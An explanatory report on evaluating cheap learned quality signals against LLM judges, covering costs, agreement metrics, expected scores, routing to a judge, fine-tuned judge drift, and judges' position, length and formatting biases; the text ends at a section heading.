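# Using LLM judges as the reference standard for cheaper learned quality signals

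## Judges, cheap signals and reference standards

An LLM judge, or judge for short, is a large language model that a developer prompts to score, label or compare pieces of text. The prompt states the criteria in ordinary language, and the model returns a number, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use judges because they usually cost far less than human raters, but judges still cost too much to run over every document in a training corpus or the millions of answers that a model writes during training. Developers use a cheap signal for work of that size, meaning any quality score that costs much less per item than the judge.

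A cheap signal may be worthless, so it needs testing. The common test is to run the signal and the judge on the same sample of texts and see how well the signal reproduces the judge's verdicts. The judge then acts as the reference standard, medical researchers' term for the measurement they test a new one against.

### The chain from quality to cheap signal

The judge and the cheap signal are the last two links in a chain of four. The first link is the target quality, the property the developer wants to know about, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a web page would teach a reader anything. The second is human labels, the verdicts of people who have read the text. The judge is third and the cheap signal is fourth. Developers use each later link in place of the one before it, which is too expensive or unavailable, and check it by comparing the two on a sample small enough to afford.

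For most kinds of text, no source gives the true value of the target quality. The helpfulness of a reply, for example, can't be looked up the way a country's capital can.

The price of human labels depends on the expertise that the task needs. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers about 8 cents a label to mark whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models tell singular from plural "they", reports a cost of 41 cents per crowd label. The cost per usable label was 93 cents, because the researchers also had to pay the workers whose answers they discarded. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and notes that some labelling tasks take several hours.

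GPT-5.2 cost Hakimi and colleagues a tenth of a cent per label for the same TikTok comments, about one eightieth of the price of a human label. The saving depends heavily on the model, though. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that one machine label costs between $0.00002 and $0.28, a 14,000-fold range. The top of that range is more than three times the price of a crowd label in the TikTok study, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

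Even a low price per item adds up over a corpus. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick out the elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They estimated that using a judge on the whole collection would cost about $46 million at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's less expensive models. So they had a judge label a subset and trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. Such classifiers are cheap to run by comparison. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that a classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, to process 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), while a simpler classifier processed them without such a chip.

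### Kinds of cheap signal

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for an answer instead of text. It learns from pairs of answers in which people, or a judge, have marked the better one. Developers mainly use the number as the reward when training another model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the ones that score well become more likely.

Small classifiers learn to reproduce a judge's labels at a fraction of the cost. Two common ones are fastText, which uses the words and short phrases in a document, and ModernBERT, a compact language model that processes text but does not generate it. For Li, Zeller and colleagues, ModernBERT cost fifty times as much to run as fastText, so they used it only on the roughly 266 million documents that remained after earlier filtering.

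Embedding metrics score an answer by how close its embedding is to that of a reference text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such metric, DATE, for written descriptions of audio clips. DATE also rewards a description for fitting its own clip better than other descriptions do.

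A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it reads. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models read answers to mathematics and science questions. They trained probes on these models' internal states to predict the scores, from 1 to 5, that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 gave those answers. Most of the saving comes from the small model not having to write out a verdict.

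Uncertainty scores measure how unsure a model is of its own answer, on the theory that unsure answers are more often wrong. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, the simplest version takes the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced, a figure that answer length distorts. Semantic entropy instead samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers scatter over the groups. (Sampling several answers costs several times as much as sampling one, so "cheap" is relative here.)

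Of these signals, an uncertainty score doesn't depend on the judge, but a classifier or probe trained on the judge's labels may have learned the judge's mistakes too. Evaluating it against the same judge will then count those mistakes as correct.

### Why judges replaced word overlap

The older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They can't be used without a reference, and they give low scores to good answers that use different words. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered such metrics ineffective for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, which have no reference answer. An LLM judge can score answers to these questions using only a description of what counts as good.

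The practice in its present form dates from 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, along with some 3,000 expert votes. GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Liu, Iter and colleagues also published G-Eval in 2023, a method that prompts a model to write out evaluation steps and then fill in a scoring form. The models and exact figures from that year are out of date, but the acceptance of models in place of human graders has lasted. It has done so even though the MT-Bench study had already described judges that favoured longer answers and answers shown first.

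### What medicine means by a reference standard

Medicine has dealt for decades with testing one imperfect measurement against another. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, calls the test under evaluation the index test and defines the reference standard as "the best available method" for establishing whether the patient has the condition. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. The distinction matters because the best available method is often not very good. For a long time, the standard for diagnosing tears in the aorta was an X-ray of the dye-filled artery, which missed a fair number of them, and doctors used it until better scans became available.

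In language model evaluation, a judge can be either the index test or the reference standard. It is the index test when researchers check it against people. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, calls its judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the index test and its three physicians the reference standard. The physicians did not know what the judge had decided, a precaution that is also a reporting item on the medical checklist. When researchers test a cheap signal against a judge, the signal is the index test and the judge is the reference standard.

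Human labels are not a gold standard either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that two people gave the same verdict on MT-Bench 82.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. Combining several people's labels helps. When a specialist relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's votes, the specialist agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. From here on, human labels count as the truth unless the text says otherwise, but this is only a convention.

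### Sensitivity, specificity, J and AUROC

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, and 600 of the answers are truly good and 400 are bad. A judge evaluates every answer.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly bad | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All answers | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that a test passes, here 540 of 600, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of truly bad items that it fails, here 280 of 400, or 0.7. (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two values in its illustration.) Accuracy is the share of all items, good and bad, that the judge gets right, here 540 + 280 = 820 of 1,000, or 82%.

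Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that carries no information has a J of 0. Accuracy can hide that lack of information. A judge that passed all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right about 600, an accuracy of 60%, but its sensitivity of 1 and specificity of 0 would give a J of 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give J a more concrete meaning. If a share *x* of a model's answers is truly good, a judge will on average pass a share

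*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

With the numbers above, *y* = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66, so the judge labels 66% of answers good when the true figure is 60%. If a second model is truly 10 points better, the formula gives 72%, a measured gap of 6 points. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by J.

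This is why Collot and colleagues prefer J to accuracy for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) because harmless responses are so common, but the first has a higher J (0.61 to 0.49).

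They also see it as an advantage that J does not depend on the mix of good and bad items. This holds as long as the kinds of items within each group stay the same. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients who take it. Likewise, a judge that rejects 70% of bad answers when they contain crude blunders may reject far fewer when the errors are subtle, even if the number of bad answers is the same. The 0.9 and 0.7 therefore apply only to this judge on these 1,000 answers.

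Most cheap signals give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Turning that score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and each cut-off has its own sensitivity and specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the signal without choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of bad items passed at every cut-off, and the area under it equals the probability that the signal ranks a random good item above a random bad one, counting a tie as half. The example has 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of one good and one bad answer, so a signal that ranks the good answer higher in 180,000 of them, with no ties, has an AUROC of 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5. The judge has an AUROC of 0.80, with many pairs tied because it gives only a pass or fail.

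### Agreeing with the judge and measuring quality

Readers of a results table can easily mistake a signal's agreement with the judge for its accuracy in measuring quality. If the judge grades 1,000 answers, passing 120 bad ones and failing 60 good ones, a cheap signal that copies every verdict agrees with it perfectly but is right only 82% of the time. A signal that passes all 600 good answers and no others makes no errors, yet it agrees with the judge on only 820 answers, so ranking the two by agreement would put the less accurate copy first.

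The same error can affect an AUROC. When the judge supplies the labels, the 660 items it passed count as good, although 120 of them are bad, and the 340 it failed count as bad, although 60 of them are good. The AUROC then measures how well the signal separates the items the judge passed from those it failed.

Much published work stops at the first claim. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. Li, Zhang and colleagues explicitly use DeepSeek-V3's scores as gold labels because earlier research has already examined strong judges. That may be a reasonable assumption for school mathematics, but their results show only that the probes can predict DeepSeek-V3's scores. Any conclusion about the quality of the answers relies on the earlier research.

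Results in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a signal can agree with its reference standard quite often without measuring quality at all. Simple predictors were given only the surface form of two competing answers and had to guess which one the label favoured. They were right 55% to 67% of the time on five public sets of labels, and 67.4% of the time on MT-Bench's human votes. Those labels are used to check judges, which in turn serve as the reference standard for cheaper signals. A cheaper signal that mostly measures length or layout could likewise agree with a judge that favours either.

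Some studies gather evidence for both claims. Niu and colleagues first compared their audio metric with a judge, which they call an "upper-bound reference", and found that the metric separated accurate descriptions from vague ones more clearly than an older embedding metric did. They then tested the metric against human preferences in 150 pairs of descriptions. The preferred descriptions had a mean score of 90.9, compared with 49.3 for the others. This is direct evidence about quality, but the test was not very hard because the pairs included descriptions that were plainly generic or wrong.

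Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 but tested them only against human labels. These classifiers beat ones trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but only when the prompt asked GPT-5.2 the same two questions that the crowdworkers had answered. The advantage disappeared when the prompt asked one broad question instead, and the researchers could detect this only because they tested against human labels.

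## How a judge produces a score and what it costs

The choices that shape a verdict include the wording of the prompt, which made such a difference in the TikTok study, the scale, whether the judge reasons before answering, and how a program turns the output into a label.

### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot gives good answers to household questions. Each item to be judged is one question and the chatbot's answer, such as a paragraph on how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The developer puts the item into a prompt with a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. The prompt may also include an expert's reference answer, so that the judge can compare two texts without having to work out the right answer itself. The prompt also sets a scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 9.

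The judge then generates text. Many prompts ask for reasoning first and the score last, so that the score can depend on the reasoning. A short program called a parser extracts the score from the text, but this sometimes fails. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Meta feature that lets people steer their Threads feed in plain language. The judge's output was malformed for 8 of 100 requests. The researchers left those requests out of the main analysis, then checked how the results changed when those requests were counted as zero.

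A developer who needs a pass or fail also has to choose a threshold, such as 7 or more. The Threads researchers had scores from 0 to 1 and counted a post as a good match if it scored 0.8 or higher. Meta already used that threshold in its product reviews, but it hadn't been chosen using human labels, so the researchers repeated the analysis at 0.9 and 1.0.

### Single scores, comparisons and yes/no questions

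The rice example scores a single item. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers to the same question and the judge picks the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant format. The judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 7 means, but the answer it picks may still be bad. Developers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because some judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt.

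Whether direct comparison or separate scoring is more accurate depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, did better with separate scores, reaching 81.6% on MT-Bench against at most 75.4% with direct comparison. The researchers attribute this to a weaker model's inability to make good use of seeing both answers at once.

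Yes/no rubric items split the quality into separate questions. For the rice answer, one item might be "Does it give a storage time?" and another "Does it mention cooling the rice quickly?" The score is the share of items that get a yes. People can check each item more easily than an overall score of 7, and the items marked no show why a score is low. But someone has to write the items, and a flaw that no item covers doesn't lower the score.

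A yes/no verdict can also give a graded score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no combined. If "YES" has a probability of 0.50, "Yes" 0.10 and all forms of no 0.20 together, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The printed verdict would be yes, the same as for an item that scores 0.99.

### The expected score

The same idea works for a numerical scale. Before a judge prints a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the printed score keeps only one of them. The expected score uses them all:

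*s* = Σ *x* · *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the scores on the scale and *p*(*x*) is the judge's probability for score *x*, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here are two invented answers for which 7 is the most likely score.

| | *p*(5) | *p*(6) | *p*(7) | *p*(8) | *p*(9) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.40 |
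| Answer B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 7 | 6.45 |

For answer A, the expected score is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.40. The printed score of 7 doesn't show that the expected score is above 7 for A and below 7 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. With a threshold of 7, both answers pass on their printed scores, but B fails on its expected score.

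Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score picked the better answer more often than the printed score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set. When the judge scored each answer separately and without written reasoning, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties explain a good part of this gain. Llama's printed scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was right 69% of the time. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that probability-weighted scores usually did better, but the best range of scores changed with the judge and the dataset.

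The expected score adds little when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports this problem and works around it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, to a very high 10. Written reasoning makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring RewardBench answers, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's width. Across the four judges, leaving the reasoning out gave better expected scores in 30 of 40 cases. These models were from 2024 and their explanations were brief, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

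With current models, developers may not be able to turn reasoning off to get token probabilities. OpenAI rejects requests to turn it off in GPT-6.2 Astra, its recommended model for most reasoning work, and in GPT-6.2 Sol. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation. A developer who can't get the probabilities has to estimate the expected score by running the judge several times and averaging the results.

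### Run-to-run variation

Repeated runs differ because the model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If the judge scores answers A and B once each, A scores higher 62.5% of the time, the two tie 29.5% of the time, and B scores higher 8% of the time. Each answer's score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is realistic because GPT-4o's 0.103 is also about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

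Averaging *k* independent runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of *k*, so sixteen runs bring it down to 0.2 points at sixteen times the price. Setting the temperature to zero is cheaper. The model then always takes the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but doesn't make the score any finer, so A and B tie at 7 every time.

A judge that reasons before scoring can give the same input different scores on different runs, even when its final probabilities strongly favor one score. Those probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, and a second run may produce different reasoning and a different score. To measure this variation, the developer has to repeat the whole call.

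### The judge as a versioned instrument

A developer can change the labels without changing the model, as when answer B's label changed only because its score was read differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore treat the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. (Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the model picks tokens.) A check against human labels applies to the whole combination. Changing any part creates a new reference standard, and the old check may no longer hold.

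The researchers follow this rule in their own study. Their judge sorted posts into irrelevant, partly relevant and relevant, and people agreed with 94.4% of the "relevant" verdicts in a sample. The same judge also scored posts from 0 to 1, but the researchers don't apply the 94.4% figure to posts that scored 0.8 or more, which they call "judge-qualified". Meta keeps the prompt, model version and decoding settings secret, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the judge.

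A judge can also change without the developer changing anything. OpenAI offers some models under names ending in "latest" and redirects those names when a newer model comes out. A team that uses such a name for its judge then gets a new reference standard each time. Specifying an exact version prevents this until the provider retires it. Before switching, a team can run the old and new judges on the same items to see how many labels change.

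### The price of a million verdicts

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists that model, one of the strongest on public sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, at $0.10 and $0.50.

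If a judge scores one million documents of 1,500 tokens each, and the instructions and rubric add 500 tokens to every call, the input totals 2 billion tokens. If the judge writes 200 tokens per document, including any reasoning, the output totals 200 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the input costs $16,000 and the output costs $8,000.

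| Judge | 10,000 documents | 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $240 | $24,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $60 | $6,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $3 | $300 |

Alternatively, the developer can have the judge label 10,000 documents, then train a small classifier on those labels, using embeddings of the documents as input. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its cheapest embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding all million documents costs $30. The classifier itself costs almost nothing to train and run. With Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge, the total is about $270, roughly 1% of the price of judging everything. The developer should keep some of the 10,000 labels, perhaps 2,000, out of training to test the classifier.

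With GPT-6 Luna, the same plan costs $33 instead of $300, and the saving wouldn't pay for a day of a programmer's time. So at this size the classifier makes sense only if the task needs an expensive judge. That changes with a billion documents, which would cost $300,000 to judge with Luna, $24 million to judge with Claude Fable 5.2, and $30,000 to embed.

OpenAI charges half price for judge calls sent as a batch. Providers also charge less for prompt text they have already processed and stored, such as a rubric that is the same in every call. Repeating a 2,000-token rubric a million times would cost $16,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's full rate, but about $400 at the rate for stored text, plus a charge for storing it.

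### Reasoning, pairs and waiting time

Reasoning can cost more than everything else combined. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although the developer never sees them, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. At Claude Fable 5.2's output rate, 1,000 reasoning tokens per document would add $40,000 to the $24,000 cost of judging a million documents. Each verdict would then cost 6.4 cents, close to the 8 cents paid for a crowdworker's label in the TikTok study, though TikTok comments are much shorter than these documents.

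Comparing every pair of *n* candidates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judge calls, which is 6 calls for 4 candidates, 45 for 10 and 4,950 for 100. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these figures. Scoring 100 candidates one at a time takes 100 calls. Comparing all pairs of the million documents would take about 500 billion calls.

Judges are also slow. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, timed a small reward model and a strong judge, DeepSeek-R1, on RewardBench. The reward model took 107 seconds on four data-centre chips, while sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds. Much of that time was due to the service's limit of 200 requests a minute. At that rate, 2,985 requests take about 15 minutes however fast the model is. Such delays matter most in reinforcement learning, where training can't continue until the scores arrive.

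### Sending only the uncertain items to the judge

Xu and colleagues propose a compromise called routing. A reward model evaluates most items, and the judge evaluates only those for which the reward model's uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertainty is higher on items the reward model is likely to get wrong.

Their reward model estimates how much better one answer is than another. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 6,766 pairs with human preferences. An added component measures how far a new pair lies from the training data, and pairs beyond a threshold distance go to DeepSeek-R1. A pair can also be uncertain because the answers are about equally good, but the researchers deliberately don't use that uncertainty for routing. People would disagree about such a pair too, so a stronger judge has little to add. It can help more with kinds of text the reward model has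 hardly seen.

The chosen model compares pairs of answers because the uncertainty of a single reward score is hard to define. Human preferences determine only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a question changes no preference, so two equally good reward models can give the same answer very different scores.

To test whether choosing pairs by uncertainty score helped, they also sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. These figures are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RM-Bench, according to the benchmark's own labels. Judging by style often leads to the wrong answer on this test.

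| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Routing achieved about 70% of the improvement possible with the judge, using 44.1% of the calls. On RewardBench, where the reward model was right 87.3% of the time and the judge 92.3%, routing achieved about 85% of the improvement with 42.5% of the calls. The judge was far better than the reward model at mathematics (95.7% against 59.5% on RM-Bench) but only slightly better on safety questions (92.0% against 91.2%), so the benefit of routing depends heavily on the mix of items.

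Routing by uncertainty saved somewhat less time than the number of calls suggests, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge took 540 seconds, as long as sending a random 42.5%. For the same time, routing by uncertainty was still more accurate, at 90.6% compared with 89.1% for random routing.

The system gave a smaller benefit when used to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the judge handled 18.3% of the pairs. Sending a similar share of pairs to the judge at random gave 28.5%. But sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than using no judge, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise. Arena-Hard itself uses an LLM judge to pick the winners.

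### The shelf life of fine-tuned judges

Another way to save money is to fine-tune a judge, which means training a smaller model further on examples of good verdicts. Such a judge can match a larger prompted model, but its examples come from the chatbots available when it was trained. Singh and colleagues tested what happens when newer chatbots replace them.

One study used competition mathematics problems with known answers, so it needed no human labels. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model. The older, weaker models in the study solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained nine judges on solutions by the weaker group, using three training methods on each of three base models. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on solutions by the stronger group.

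A judge may do worse on a stronger model's solutions because its training is outdated or because the mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining on the newer solutions separates the two explanations, because the test stays the same. Retraining helped all nine judges, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judge that gained only 0.3 points had lost 4.1, so the harder test probably explains most of its loss.

On the older models' solutions, retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those solutions. A team that replaces its judge can therefore rescore old results without losing much accuracy, although individual labels may still change. Training the existing judge further on newer solutions also helped. For the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss on those solutions from 5.5 to 2.9 points.

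New questions were often a bigger problem for the judges than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on problems that were not in their training data than on new solutions to familiar problems, by as much as 10.2 points. If a team tests a fine-tuned judge only on questions it was trained on, the judge will therefore look more accurate than it is on new ones.

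## Known biases of prompted judges

Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in a judge's scores, but it can't reduce a bias, which pushes the score in the same direction on every run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 prompted judges in *Reliability without Validity*. One of them, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but had the strongest preference of all 21 for answers in a particular position in the prompt.

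### Order of presentation

Swapping two answers in a prompt can't change which one is better. If the judge's choice changes, the judge is wrong in at least one of the two orders, and the developer can detect this without human labels. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the choice changes. The net position preference is how far the first slot's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from 50%. A judge that flips on 40% of pairs, always towards the first slot, has a net preference of 20 points. If half of the flips go towards each slot, the net preference is zero, although the judge is no more consistent.

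Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier studies. For the 16 judges whose flip rates they measured in spring 2026, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct labels. Net preference on MT-Bench was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A newer model isn't always better here, since GPT-4o, almost two years older than GPT-5.4, scored 4.5. (The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason first.)

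Judges flip more often when the two texts are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges compared texts that teachers had already compared for ease of understanding, and most flips occurred on pairs that were close together in the teachers' ranking. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used only close pairs, drawn from summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The summaries of each article were about equally long and nearly paraphrases of each other. With no option to declare a tie, judges flipped on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. The researchers suspect that position decides the verdict when a judge finds little difference between the texts. Consistent with this, five judges in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed almost no preference for either position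 when they compared two identical answers and could declare a tie.

A judge flips when its verdict changes after the two answers swap places. Random errors alone can't produce a flip rate above 50%. If a judge picks the better answer with probability *p* in each order, independently, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about four open-weight judges from 2024, which together flipped on 55.4% of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a flip rate of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

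The position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. When the summaries came before the article, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped towards the second summary 3.6 times as often as towards the first. When the article came first, it flipped towards the first summary 52 times as often as towards the second. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

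The strength of the preference also changes with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the second slot in both orders for 794 of them and the first slot in both orders for one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a net preference of 4.1 points for the same model. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's order bias on the task at hand rather than rely on a published figure.

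The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a verdict that changes as a tie. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Accuracy fell because a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, while a judge that flips is right in one of the two orders. Averaging the judge's confidence over both orders avoids this loss, because the judge is usually more confident in one verdict than in the other.

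Zarei and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They allowed "equal" as an answer and had the judge compare the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But answering "equal" in both orders counts as consistent, so part of the improvement may come from pairs on which the judge no longer picks a winner.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores may still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list over repeated calls so that each score appears equally often in each position.

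### Length and formatting

A judge has a length bias if it prefers a longer answer when the extra text adds nothing. Longer answers often contain more, so a preference for them isn't enough to show bias. In the Guardian study, before the researchers controlled length, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the pairs with a decided winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those wins may have been deserved. The researchers then had a program count the words and send each summary back for rewriting until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, after which the longer summary won 57% of the time.

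Soumik separated length from content more directly. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, so the right verdict on each pair was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik scored the preference for Markdown the same way.

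| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With only fifty pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs and could be noise, but the positive length scores are too large to dismiss that way. The judges could still detect missing content. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

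Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the same five models. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used ordinary answers, whose length varies along with their quality, and they warn that the result may not hold for other rubrics. The correlation is also surprisingly low. In the study of simple predictors described earlier, surface features alone predicted 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, and these judges agreed with about 80% to 85% of the votes that weren't ties. Their verdicts should therefore show some correlation with length, unless those predictors relied mainly on layout. Soumik's pairs are better evidence on whether padding an answer helps it win.

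None of the prompts and voting schemes Soumik tested reduced length bias in every judge. Controlling the length of the answers works when the developer can have them rewritten, but not when the task is to judge existing texts. A statistical alternative is to model how the verdict depends on the difference in length, then calculate what the verdict would be if the lengths were equal.

Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. To check whether Markdown made the answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49, so most of the bias remained. Removing the formatting from all answers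 before judging them is simpler, if layout isn't part of the target quality. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) instead compresses the scores to allow for a judge's measured sensitivity to formatting. With QwQ-32B as the judge, the corrected scores still had a correlation above 0.8 with the originals.

### Different priorities

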